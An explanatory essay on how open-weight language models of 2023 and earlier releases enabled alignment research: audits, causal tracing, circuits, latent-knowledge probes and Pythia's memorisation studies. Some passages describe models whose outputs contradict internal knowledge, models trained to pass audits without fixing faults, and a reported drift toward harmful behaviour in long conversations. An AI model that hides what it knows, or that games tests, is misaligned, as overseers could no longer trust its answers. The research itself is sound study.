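# How the open-weight language models of 2023 enabled academic alignment research

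## What do model weights let a researcher do?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a useful model has billions of them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's output. Others publish them as files that anyone can download. In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, Meta released LLaMA and its successor Llama 2, and the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B. Academics who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, used all four. How much of their work needed these releases depends on what a researcher can do only with the weights.

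### Inside a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by matrices of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the intermediate numbers the model computes, called activations, change. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" produce different activations at the last word. A researcher who records the activations for many such pairs can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones.

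A gradient measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. If raising one weight by 0.001 raises the model's score for "Paris" by 0.002, the gradient of that score with respect to that weight is 2. Training computes gradients for all the weights at once and moves each weight a little in the direction that makes the right token more likely. Researchers also take gradients with respect to the input, to find which parts of a prompt an answer depends on.

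*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024) describes the usual order of training for a chat model. Pre-training on trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, produces a base model, which only continues text. If given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. After a few thousand questions with good answers, it tends to answer "Paris". Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. If people prefer polite refusals over advice on burglary, refusals become more likely.

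### What an API allows

Most people use these models through a company's website or its API, which lets a program send text to the company's servers and get text back. Text-only access is enough for a good deal of alignment research, such as counting how often a chat model refuses, flatters or contradicts itself. Some APIs also return token probabilities. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a company could also offer its base model through an API without releasing the weights.

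A few companies have let customers fine-tune models on company servers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) lists what OpenAI's service allowed in June 2025. A customer could upload up to 512 MB of data, pick one of three training methods and set a few options, such as the number of passes through the data. The customer saw the training loss, validation loss and token accuracy, but never the weights or activations. That is enough access for some questions. One group, for example, taught models made-up facts in the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't then supply "B is A". It ran the experiment on GPT-3 through the API as well as on LLaMA, and the 3,600 training examples were well under the upload limit.

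OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that haven't recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to start new fine-tuning jobs since July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the option on January 6, 2027.

Researchers who have the weights on their own machine can record any activation, compute any gradient and train with new methods of their own, rather than choosing from a fixed set of options. They can also delete a layer or add a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the activations to change what the model does) and see how the output changes.

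### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the type of access matters for audits, in which outsiders inspect an AI system for risks, but most of its argument applies to research in general. The paper borrows three terms from software testing. Black-box access allows only queries and their outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper adds a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

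The case for giving auditors a model's weights rests largely on how little they can establish through queries alone. A single query can show that a model is able to give a harmful answer, but a thousand queries that produce none prove rather little, because nobody can try every possible prompt and auditors try only those that occur to them. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much either, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the computation that produced them.

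Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency of a chat model to pander to its user, to illustrate what access to activations adds. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell which of the two the user mentioned. If no classifier can, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than a large number of harmless transcripts.

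I̶t is fair to doubt that many cases would come out so cleanly.

A classifier can fail because it is too simple, and a successful one shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect and grant that some black-box attacks on language models do about as well as white-box ones. White-box access still widens the range of what researchers can find, because they can use gradients to find failures that people would be unlikely to stumble on, and fine-tuning to bring out abilities that safety training had only hidden.

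*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for black-box access. Queries test how a system will behave in practice, and the same test works on a model of any design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an audit needs more. Casper and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since they want white-box access in addition to queries. It is harder to settle whether the benefits of white-box access justify the risk of leaking weights or trade secrets.

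Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need a copy of the weights. Under what they call de facto white-box access, the auditor's code runs on the company's servers, where it can read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. They say this permits every white-box technique and rules out only copying the weights. An auditor might also develop a test on a mock model and submit it to run on the real one, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Some internal quantities would let a recipient reconstruct the weights, so the company has to control what leaves the server. They describe the design of such an API as an open research problem.

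If companies had offered this in 2023, academics could have done much of their work on activations without downloading anything. Companies mostly didn't, and progress since has been slow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that even the outside evaluators whom companies invite to test new models often get only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it.

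### Repeating an experiment

Another advantage of a downloaded copy is that it doesn't change, which matters even to researchers who never examine the model's internals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The model hadn't necessarily lost an ability, but the March figure no longer described how the service behaved in June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a later study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

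Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, its code-writing model. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. After protests, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers, but only for a limited period.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that a known version of an open-weight model is fixed by definition. This holds only for those who keep a copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study of eight model variants on a hosting service, which withdrew four of them a month after the measurements. One of the four was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes. Fixed weights also don't make a careless study reproducible. *Reflections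 on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started with 69 software-engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and ended with a partial reproduction of two. The obstacles were mostly ordinary problems such as missing files, poor documentation and broken code.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model need only have downloadable weights. Miller and colleagues reserve the term "open source" for models that also have public code, adequately documented training data and a permissive licence. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the distinction matters for research. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are open-weight models without public training data, whereas EleutherAI also published Pythia's training data and code.

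Someone who downloads Llama 2 gets what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, and very little of what they call outside-the-box access. A researcher with the weights can test whether the model reproduces a given passage from memory, but needs the training data to find out how many times the passage occurred in training.

### What fits on a university's machines

Researchers can use a model's weights only if they can load them, and the usual limit is the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In 2023 a top consumer card had 24 GB and a data-centre card had up to 80 GB. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB and fits on the consumer card.

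Training takes far more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculate in *ZeRO* that training with Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, takes 16 bytes per weight. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. Adam also keeps a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the squared gradient, which take 4 bytes each.

| Number of weights | Holding the model (2 bytes each) | Full fine-tuning with Adam (16 bytes each) |
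|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 176 billion | 352 GB | 2,816 GB |

The last row is the size of BLOOM, an open model of 2022. Holding it in memory takes five 80 GB cards, and full fine-tuning takes 36. These figures are minimums, because training must also store activations. For a model of 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB in a typical run, or about 8 GB if the program recomputes most of them as needed.

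Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets researchers fine-tune a model with far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning needs. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be expressed as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. They freeze the original matrix W and train only B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

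LoRA saves memory because only the numbers in A and B need gradients and running averages, and so take the full 16 bytes each, while every frozen weight takes 2. Adapting two such weight matrices in each of 32 layers, as one might in a 7-billion-weight model, means training 4.2 million numbers, which take 67 MB at 16 bytes each. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, up to GPT-3, where training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

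Activations still use memory. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured about 31 GB for LoRA training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, roughly twice the size of the weights. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each reduced that to about 8 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and Pagnoni, May 2023) had introduced this combination and used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB card. The same model would have needed more than a terabyte at 16 bytes a weight.

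### When did research depend on the 2023 releases?

LoRA is two years older than LLaMA, and people had downloaded language models before 2023. So the fact that a paper used Llama 2 doesn't show that it needed Llama 2. A line of research depended on the 2023 releases only if it meets three conditions:

1. It needed weights, because no API then on offer would have done.
2. It needed a property that no earlier open model had, such as safety training or a long series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).
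3. It fitted university hardware.

A study that sends questions to a chat model and counts refusals does not need weights, even if the researchers ran Llama 2 on their own machines. A study of how a base model stores facts does need weights, but it did not need a 2023 model if GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have served. A study of the activations behind a chat model's refusals is more likely to have depended on the 2023 releases, provided that no earlier open model had comparable training. Whether a study depended on the 2023 models because of hardware limits is harder to judge than whether it needed weights or a property that earlier models lacked. A group with one consumer card could run a 7-billion-parameter model and train it with LoRA, while a group with a server of eight 80 GB cards could have loaded BLOOM, a much larger model from 2022, though not fine-tuned it in full.

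Research that fails this strict test may still have benefited from the releases. For example, a group that only counts a model's refusals has good reason to prefer a downloaded model if it wants others to be able to repeat the count five years later.

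## Did earlier open models already enable alignment research?

Researchers had been downloading language models for four years before LLaMA, and several of the best-known interpretability papers of 2022 relied on them. The models came from OpenAI, which was hesitant to release GPT-2; EleutherAI, a volunteer group that favored full openness; Meta; and BigScience, a publicly funded collaboration in France.

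### The releases of 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account, explains that the company held back the others for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

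OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2. EleutherAI built open alternatives, releasing GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) give AI safety and interpretability as main reasons for the release, since some abilities appear only in models above a certain size. They reject the argument that withholding weights prevents harm, because they think the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

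Meta's OPT followed in May 2022. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) offered versions with up to 66 billion parameters for download, and one with 175 billion on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists the licence as non-commercial. BLOOM had no such restrictions. BigScience, a collaboration that began with the company Hugging Face and French language researchers, trained it on a public supercomputer, and more than 1,200 people registered to take part. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe a model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), is dated 6 July 2022.

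| Model | Released | Number of weights | Memory for the largest version, at 2 bytes per weight | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 3 GB | Open download, in stages |
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 125 million to 2.7 billion | 5 GB | Open download |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 12 GB | Open download |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20 billion | 40 GB | Open download, permissive licence |
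| OPT | May 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | 350 GB (132 GB for the 66-billion version) | Non-commercial licence; largest version on request |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 560 million to 176 billion | 352 GB | Open download, Responsible AI License |

GPT-J fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues recommend two such cards or one workstation card. A university group with a modest budget could therefore run every model in four of these six families, and the smaller models in the other two.

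### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of GPT-2 has two parts. Attention copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The researchers wanted to know which part, in which layer, supplies "Seattle" when the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown".

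Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations. In the second they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third they keep the noise but restore one saved activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation helped carry the fact.

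"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) examined how the largest GPT-2 recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, to its noise-free value recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward network's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The paper concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

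If so, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one such network. Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix W in the network as a lookup table, which turns a key k (the activations for "Space Needle") into a value v (what the model recalls about it). To install a new value they replace W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that usually occur, and using it minimizes the change's effect on other facts.

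"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its method of editing a model's weights on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still the more likely one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also installed the false answers, but it lowered that figure to 40.4%. The method worked about as well on GPT-J.

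This is good evidence that the middle layers can supply facts, but weaker evidence that a given fact was stored in the edited layer, because a change in one place may override information held in another. The edits also work in only one direction, so a model that has learned a new fact about the Space Needle needs a second edit before it gives the matching answer about Seattle.

The experiment replaces activations in the middle of a run and rewrites a weight matrix, which no API available at the time would have allowed. But the main model dated from 2019 and took only 3 GB. The work was also alignment research by its funding, since three of its four researchers had an AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Later researchers applied the same edit to newer models, including a Pythia model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

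### A circuit in the smallest GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) addressed a narrower question using GPT-2 small, a model a twelfth of that size. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The researchers, from the non-profit Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, wanted to explain the whole computation behind that one word.

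GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head determines which earlier tokens to copy information from and what information to copy. The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Then they looked for the heads that feed into the ones they had found.

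The researchers identified 26 heads, some of which detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to make the last group attend less to "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the explanation, the researchers switched off all the other heads by fixing each one's output at an average value. The full model's internal score for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than its score for "John", which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. The 26 heads alone kept 87% of that margin.

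Wang and colleagues looked for gaps in their account and found some. When they removed the heads that copy the name, the margin fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether performance fell equally in both. It roughly did when the heads were picked at random, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, the two differed by up to 87% of the original margin, so the full model must have had ways to do the task that the circuit lacked. They also left the feed-forward networks largely unexplained.

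Still, the circuit did help them predict a mistake. If the model relies on noticing the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. (They concede that someone could have found this without the circuit.)

Researchers were still using the example in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main parts but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. A newer or larger model would have made the original study harder. Wang and colleagues found heads that did not fit the pattern even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up.

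### Looking for what a model knows

The central worry of alignment is that a model's output might contradict information in its activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) addressed this directly by training a probe for truth without any labels. An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled true or false, which they can't provide for questions they can't answer.

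They turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" versions and for all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

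[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small if the probe gives at least one of the statements a low probability. The total is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, so the second term penalizes an undecided probe.

Burns and colleagues tested a probe trained without labels on six open models, including GPT-J and Google's T5, using ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the average because its training had included most of the test sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. For GPT-J the figures were 61.7% and 56.0%. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%, so the models contained much information that the new method did not recover.

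"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested whether putting wrongly answered questions before the real one would lead models to make more mistakes. Most models were unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while a probe of its internal activations stayed about 83% accurate. This difference was the result that mattered for alignment, but only one model showed it.

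Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in the method is specific to knowledge. A probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with a z, and the reverse for questions without one, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The loss is therefore zero, and a probe that tracked truth could not score better.

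This proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so the group, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them had learned to detect the added word. In a more natural test, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of the review, and the probes learned her opinion. An older and simpler method, which takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most, gave much the same results, so relying on logical consistency seems to have contributed little.

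The criticism is convincing, because a method that detects whichever feature is most prominent cannot be trusted where nobody can check the answers, which is where it was meant to be used. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by first removing distracting features. Models may still represent truth, and the probes trained with labels suggest that they represent something useful.

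The critics used T5, a fine-tuned version of it, and Chinchilla, an unreleased Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Neither the proposal nor its refutation used any of the open-weight models released in 2023.

### Memorised text and human preferences

Privacy research needed new models even less. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a study of whether outsiders can extract training text from GPT-2, using the model's output and token probabilities, which an API can supply. But OpenAI had not released the training text, so outsiders could not search it themselves to confirm a match. They could do so with GPT-Neo and GPT-J because EleutherAI had published those models' training data, the Pile. Black and colleagues list later papers on memorisation and on duplicated training text among the work that earlier open releases had made possible.

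Training on human preferences also began on GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI applied RLHF to it and published the code and the resulting models. In 2022 two free software libraries made RLHF easier to apply to other models: RL4LMs, from a group led by the Allen Institute for AI, and trlX, from CarperAI, an offshoot of EleutherAI.

The recipe was public, and the smaller models needed little enough memory to train. At 16 bytes per weight, full training of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 takes about 12 GB before activations. GPT-J takes 96 GB and GPT-NeoX-20B takes 320 GB. RLHF needs further memory for the reward model and usually for an untouched copy of the original model, though LoRA greatly reduces these figures. A determined university group could have trained GPT-J on preferences in 2022, but it would have had to build its own assistant before studying it. The published attempts to reproduce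 RLHF in full came later.

### What the earlier models lacked

All six releases were base models, and none had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Google had fine-tuned T5 to follow instructions, and Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM improved after fine-tuning on many tasks written as prompts. This training teaches a model to summarise or classify on request, but not when to refuse.

Companies had models with safety measures, but outsiders could not inspect them. When Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 at detecting hate speech, OPT did better. They could only speculate about why, and one of their two explanations was that OpenAI's API might have added safety controls to the original GPT-3.

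The open models were also weak for their size. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-J questions with two possible answers, balanced so that guessing would score 50%, and its own answers scored 56%.Yet the gap between a model's internal knowledge and its answers is hard to study when the answers are so close to guesswork. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks, but it took at least five 80 GB GPUs to load, so universities could rarely run a model that good on their own machines.

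Checkpoints were scarce too. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists one for each GPT-2 model, as few as two for some OPT models, and eight for some BLOOM models. GPT-NeoX-20B was an exception, with a checkpoint saved by EleutherAI every 1,000 steps over a run of 150,000. But storing all 150 or so would take about 6,000 GB, and because they came from a single model, researchers couldn't use them to compare small and large models trained on the same text in the same order.

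### Did 2023 open new questions?

Arguably, the open models of 2023 only expanded an existing practice. Causal tracing, circuit analysis, unsupervised probing and code for preference training had all been published before LLaMA. Researchers also kept using the older models. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 much-cited papers on GPT-2 and found that 49 needed its weights. The opposing argument is that how interesting a method is depends on the model it is applied to, and that before 2023 only a few companies could apply these methods to anything like the assistants people were starting to use.

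Earlier open models were enough for research on facts and circuits in language models. These studies needed access to weights, but GPT-2 met all their requirements, and its small size helped. Newer models let researchers check whether the findings were specific to GPT-2, which is valuable but addresses an existing question. The case is even clearer for memorisation, where GPT-J was a better subject than Llama 2 or Mistral 7B because its training data was public.

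It is harder to say how much the search for latent knowledge depended on the 2023 models. Researchers proposed and refuted the method using older models, so this line of research would have existed anyway. But its most important test required a model that gives wrong answers while its activations still point to the right ones, and Burns and colleagues found only one model that their prompts could mislead. Later groups had a better chance of finding others because they could run stronger models on the same hardware.

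Researchers could use GPT-NeoX-20B to study how behaviour develops during training in one model, and Pythia to compare that development across model sizes. The earlier models also supported only some research on preference training. Universities could run the procedure at small scale from 2019, but none of these six releases was a finished assistant whose internals they could study.

Earlier open models did not enable research on safety training itself, such as how a model represents a harmful request, what makes it refuse, and how easily further fine-tuning undoes the refusal. GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM had no trained refusals to examine, and researchers could not see the activations behind a refusal through an API that returned only text.

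## What did Pythia's checkpoints make possible?

EleutherAI built the Pythia models, which have no trained refusals, so that researchers could follow how a model's behaviour develops during training. Most releases contain only the finished model, which has already acquired its biases and memorised data such as phone numbers. Pythia's checkpoints, saved throughout training, let researchers find out when a model acquired each of these.

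### The suite

Biderman and colleagues trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Each model read about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so the models that used it trained on it for about one and a half passes.

EleutherAI trained each Pythia model for 143,000 steps, updating its weights at each step using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2 million tokens per step. It saved the weights once before training, ten times during the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps, making 154 checkpoints per model. It released all of them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use.

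The eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI published a tool that reconstructs every batch. If a model can do something at step 60,000 that it couldn't do at step 59,000, a researcher can look up the roughly one million sequences it was trained on in between. This doesn't identify a cause, because those sequences contain 2 billion tokens and earlier text may have mattered too. But it suggests what text to change in an experiment that retrains the model from a checkpoint.

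The earlier families were poorly suited to this. Most had few checkpoints. Every model in the GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, had at least 30, but the models differed in their code, tokenizers and data order. Meta had not released OPT's training data. When a BLOOM training run went wrong, BigScience restarted it from an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem, so the training data differ slightly between BLOOM models.

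In 2021, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues released ten GPT-2 training runs with 600 checkpoints each, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues point out in *PolyPythias* (2025). Biderman and colleagues were therefore not quite right to describe Pythia's 154 checkpoints per model as far more than any other public suite offered. But the GPT-2 models came in only two sizes, 124 million and 355 million parameters, while Pythia's came in eight.

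Few universities could have produced a suite like Pythia themselves. One set of eight models took 136,070 hours of GPU time. EleutherAI trained two sets, then trained both again because some settings in the first version had differed between model sizes. Training all four sets on a server with eight GPUs would have taken almost eight years. Using the models requires much less hardware, since even the largest takes only 24 GB of memory.

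Storage can still be a problem, since all 154 checkpoints of the largest model take about 3,700 GB. Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how the distribution of weights changes during training. They used only models of up to 1 billion parameters because larger ones require more resources, and they read selected layers from disk rather than loading every checkpoint into memory.

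### Changing the text and training again

Biderman and colleagues used the suite to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender bias. They took checkpoints of four of the deduplicated models from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the last 7% of training on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried replacing the pronouns in the last 21%.

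One of Biderman and colleagues' tests, WinoBias, uses sentences about two people with different occupations. In a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". All the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the originals. The largest of them, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell, mostly in the larger models, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the researchers were unsure whether the test was reliable. The models' general ability to predict text hardly declined.

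Because only the pronouns in the training data differed, a researcher could attribute a change in bias to them. That wouldn't be possible with two models whose datasets differed in many ways. The experiment is more useful for studying what causes bias than for removing it, since a model that reverses stereotypes is still biased.

It also took fairly little compute. Seven percent of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's training comes to about 2,300 GPU-hours, or 12 days on a server with eight GPUs. Unlike EleutherAI, however, outsiders cannot continue the original run exactly from a public checkpoint. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, note that the released models come without the running averages that the Adam algorithm keeps for each weight, so outsiders have to rebuild or estimate them.

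### Which text will a model memorise?

A model that can reproduce its training text may reveal private information. Biderman and colleagues suspected that models memorise more of the text that appears late in training, because less training remains to incorporate it into their internal representations. If so, developers could protect sensitive text by placing it early in the training data.

Biderman and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If a sequence's position in the training order makes no difference, memorised sequences should be scattered at random, and the number in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution. The counts fit that distribution very closely, with and without deduplication of the training data. Moving a sequence therefore won't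 stop a model from memorising it. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting sensitive text at the beginning of training, because developers can then check for memorisation before they have paid for the whole run.

That advice is useful only if an early check predicts the final result. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* by comparing what the largest Pythia model memorised with what smaller finished models had memorised, and with what the largest model itself had memorised partway through training.

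Precision and recall measure how well such a forecast works. Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the final model memorises, and recall is the share of sequences memorised by the final model that the forecast caught. A developer worried about privacy cares more about recall, because a missed sequence leaves them with an expensive model that leaks data, while a false alarm only leads them to abandon a cheap one.

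| Source of the forecast | Approximate share of the 12-billion model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70-million model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
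| 12-billion model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model has memorised a sequence, a large one almost certainly will. But a small model's failure to memorise a sequence is only weak evidence that a large one won't, and that is the case developers care about. After 58% of its training, the largest model had memorised only 71% of the test sequences it would eventually memorise. A fully trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, which takes about the same compute, had memorised a somewhat larger share of what the largest model memorised, although the two figures come from different samples of text. The compute comparison uses the standard approximation that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

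This result was disappointing. An early draft had reported higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and the group published a correction. They chose Pythia because no other suite had public data, a fixed data order and enough checkpoints at every size. This also meant that nobody could repeat the analysis on another family of models to see whether the numbers were specific to Pythia.

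Three years later, Eichin and colleagues found earlier signs of memorisation. For each model they studied, they sampled 128 sequences, half of which the finished model had memorised. Each half contained both rare sequences and frequent ones, which occurred more than five times in the training text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average prediction error on frequent memorised sequences diverged from that on the others by step 256. For rare memorised sequences, this happened by step 1,000, still less than 1% of the way through training.

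To explain the difference, the group simulated a training step on each sequence and measured how directly it would improve the model's prediction of that same sequence. A score of 1 means the weights move in exactly the best direction, and 0 means the movement is irrelevant to the prediction. Frequent memorised sequences scored 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training, rare memorised ones about 0.25, and the rest about 0.18. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent sequences but, on average, did not affect what it had learned about the rare ones. This may be why some text has to recur many times before a model memorises it, while other text does not.

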